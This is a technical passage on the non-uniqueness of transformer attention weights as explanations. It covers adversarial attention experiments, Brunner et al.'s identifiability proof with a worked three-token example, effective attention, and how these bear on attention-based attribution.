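Wiegreffe and Pinter reasonably conclude that searching text by text considerably exaggerates how easy it is to change attention, but their results support Jain and Wallace more than their paper's title suggests. On three of the four datasets, the adversarial model did about as well as the original with very different attention. On IMDB, the two models' predicted probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average. The change in attention clearly reduced accuracy only on the diabetes records.

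The table also shows that some tasks barely need learned attention. On SST, using equal weights lowered the model's score by less than 0.01. The same was true of two news datasets, which Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped because attention can hardly explain a prediction that does not need it.

The simple model did much better with the original weights than with the adversarial ones on every dataset except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the original weights capture something meaningful about the words. But the experiment tests whether the weights help another model, as the student tests of simulability do. The adversarial model's encoder may have moved the evidence to unusual positions. Its attention weights could then faithfully show where its head finds that evidence, even though they are useless to a model without the same encoder.

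Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining objection is that a prediction can have more than one explanation. A review might contain several passages that would each justify a positive rating. If an explanation only has to be plausible, it does not matter that others exist. But they accept that uniqueness is a reasonable requirement for faithful explanations. They say that their own adversarial models should worry anyone who looks to attention for the one true explanation of a prediction.

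### An exact version for one head

These experiments found predictions that were nearly the same, but Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights in a transformer can give exactly the same prediction.

For one token, a head outputs r = Σ_j A_j v_j. Suppose each attention weight A_j changes by δ_j, and the changes satisfy

Σ_j δ_j = 0 and Σ_j δ_j v_j = 0

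The first condition keeps the sum of the weights at 1, so the new weights are valid as long as none is negative. The second keeps the head's output the same, because Σ_j (A_j + δ_j) v_j = r + 0. The rest of the model therefore receives the same vector, and the prediction cannot change.

The gradients at the attention weights do not change either. The gradient g at the head's output depends only on that output and the layers above, and the value vectors are the same, so every u_j = g · v_j is unchanged. Gradient times attention changes from A_j u_j to (A_j + δ_j) u_j. The changes sum to g · Σ_j δ_j v_j = 0, so the total stays at g · r while credit moves from some tokens to others.

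For example, suppose three tokens have one-dimensional value vectors 1, 2 and 3, and the prediction is the head's output. Then g = 1 and each u_j equals v_j. Adding (0.2, −0.4, 0.2) to the attention weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and the prediction is 2 with either set of weights.

| Token | u_j | Original weight | New weight | Original gradient times attention | New gradient times attention | Original effect of masking | New effect of masking |
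|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.25 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.25 | −0.67 |

Gradient times attention ranks token 2 first with the original weights and token 3 first with the new ones. Both rankings are valid because setting token 3's weight to zero lowers the prediction by 0.6 with the original weights and by 1.2 with the new ones, which matches token 3's scores. Masking token 3, which rescales the other weights, also has a larger effect with the new weights. The two sets of weights give the same prediction, but changing them affects it by different amounts.

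### When such changes are possible

The changes δ_j must satisfy one equation for their sum and one for each entry of the value vectors. With n tokens and d entries per value vector, there are d + 1 equations in n unknowns, so a non-zero solution exists whenever n is greater than d + 1. Softmax weights are positive, so adding a small enough multiple of any solution keeps them positive.

BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so exact alternatives always exist for inputs of 66 tokens or more. With 128 tokens, the weights can move in at least 63 independent directions without changing the prediction. In a model that reads left to right, only the tokens visible so far count, so the guarantee starts at the 66th token. Alternatives can also exist for shorter inputs. For instance, if two tokens have the same value vector, attention can shift between them without changing the prediction.

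The possible changes may still be small. Brunner and colleagues point out that when nearly all the attention is on one token, most changes would soon push one of the other weights below zero. Heads that attend almost entirely to an attention sink should therefore have few substantially different weights that give the same prediction.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, raise an objection similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's. A head computes its attention scores from queries and keys, which limits the patterns it can produce. If each key has 64 entries, the score matrix can have at most 64 linearly independent rows. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each of a set of IMDB reviews 66 to 128 tokens long, and found that every alternative would need a score matrix with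 more than 64 independent rows.

This shows that a head cannot produce most of the alternative attention weights in the proof. It does not rule out every alternative, because Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed the matrices at random, and such matrices nearly always have as many independent rows as possible. They accept that attention weights can still fail to be unique.

A proposed remedy is to give each value vector at least as many entries as the longest input has tokens. In a one-layer classifier with 512 entries per value vector, the attention weights were unique for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. With the usual 64 entries per key, this version was more accurate than the standard design on all ten datasets, but it also had more parameters.

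### Keeping only the part that affects the output

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the ambiguity by subtracting the part of the weights that the value vectors cancel out. The result, *effective attention*, is the weight vector with the smallest Euclidean length that gives the same output. In the example above, both sets of weights reduce to (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). Effective attention weights need not sum to 1, as here, and they can also be negative.

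Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared effective attention with ordinary attention in BERT on five tasks. Vertical stripes in an attention map come mostly from attention to special tokens such as the separator. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of maps with mainly vertical stripes fell from 27.9% with ordinary attention to 11.5% with effective attention. On most tasks, the separator was much less prominent in effective attention, but the classification token was not.

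The result for the separator partly follows from the definition of effective weights. Each effective weight equals v_j · z, where z is the same vector for every token in the row, so tokens with short value vectors, such as BERT's separator, tend to get small effective weights.

Effective attention is a questionable basis for attribution because it depends only on the head's output and value vectors. Two sets of weights that give the same output therefore have the same effective attention, even when ablating them changes the prediction by different amounts. In the example, multiplying the effective weights by u_j gives token 3 a score of 1.29, but zeroing its original weight lowers the prediction by only 0.6.

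*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes a variant whose weights do sum to 1. It assigns a third of the attention to each token in the example. The paper also claims to prove that these weights are never negative, which would make them ordinary attention weights, but the claim is false. With value vectors of 0, 1 and 5 and attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the method gives weights of 0.61, 0.47 and −0.08.

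### What non-uniqueness rules out

Different attention weights can give the same prediction, so a heat map alone cannot show that the model would have answered differently if it had attended elsewhere. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, for example, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of function tokens such as "the", "of" and commas, which increased the average attention to them by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve overall in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and may have become worse in a 3-billion-parameter one.

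Dangal and Shakya go too far in inferring that function tokens contribute through what their vectors contain and not through the attention they receive, since attention is how those vectors reach other positions. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away, while the null results are for tokens 40 to 90 positions away.

We can explain what a model did with the attention weights it computed even if other weights would have given the same prediction. For example, gradient times attention can correctly describe how a head combined its value vectors on one input. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, argue that this non-uniqueness fundamentally undermines raw attention maps as causal explanations. This is right if the explanation claims that the pattern was necessary, but an adversarial model with different attention is a different model,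 and its existence does not show that the original model's weights had no effect. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, take the more moderate position that attention maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then need to test by intervening on the model.

Fine distinctions between tokens are less meaningful when different attention weights can give the same prediction. If two tokens have the same value vector, only their combined attention affects the head's output, so how a heat map divides credit between them has no bearing on the prediction. The sum of their gradient-times-attention scores is the same however the head divides its attention between them, so reporting the sum is safer.

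Gradients can also give different explanations when predictions agree. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that people can alter a model's gradient explanations while leaving its predictions almost unchanged.

Meta-gradient methods such as SMaT face a similar problem. SMaT builds its heat maps from the teacher's queries and keys, so two teachers that make the same predictions could get different head coefficients, and one might train a student better than the other. The simple model's poor results with adversarial weights suggest that the difference could be large. Running SMaT on an original model and an adversarial copy could test this, but nobody appears to have done so.
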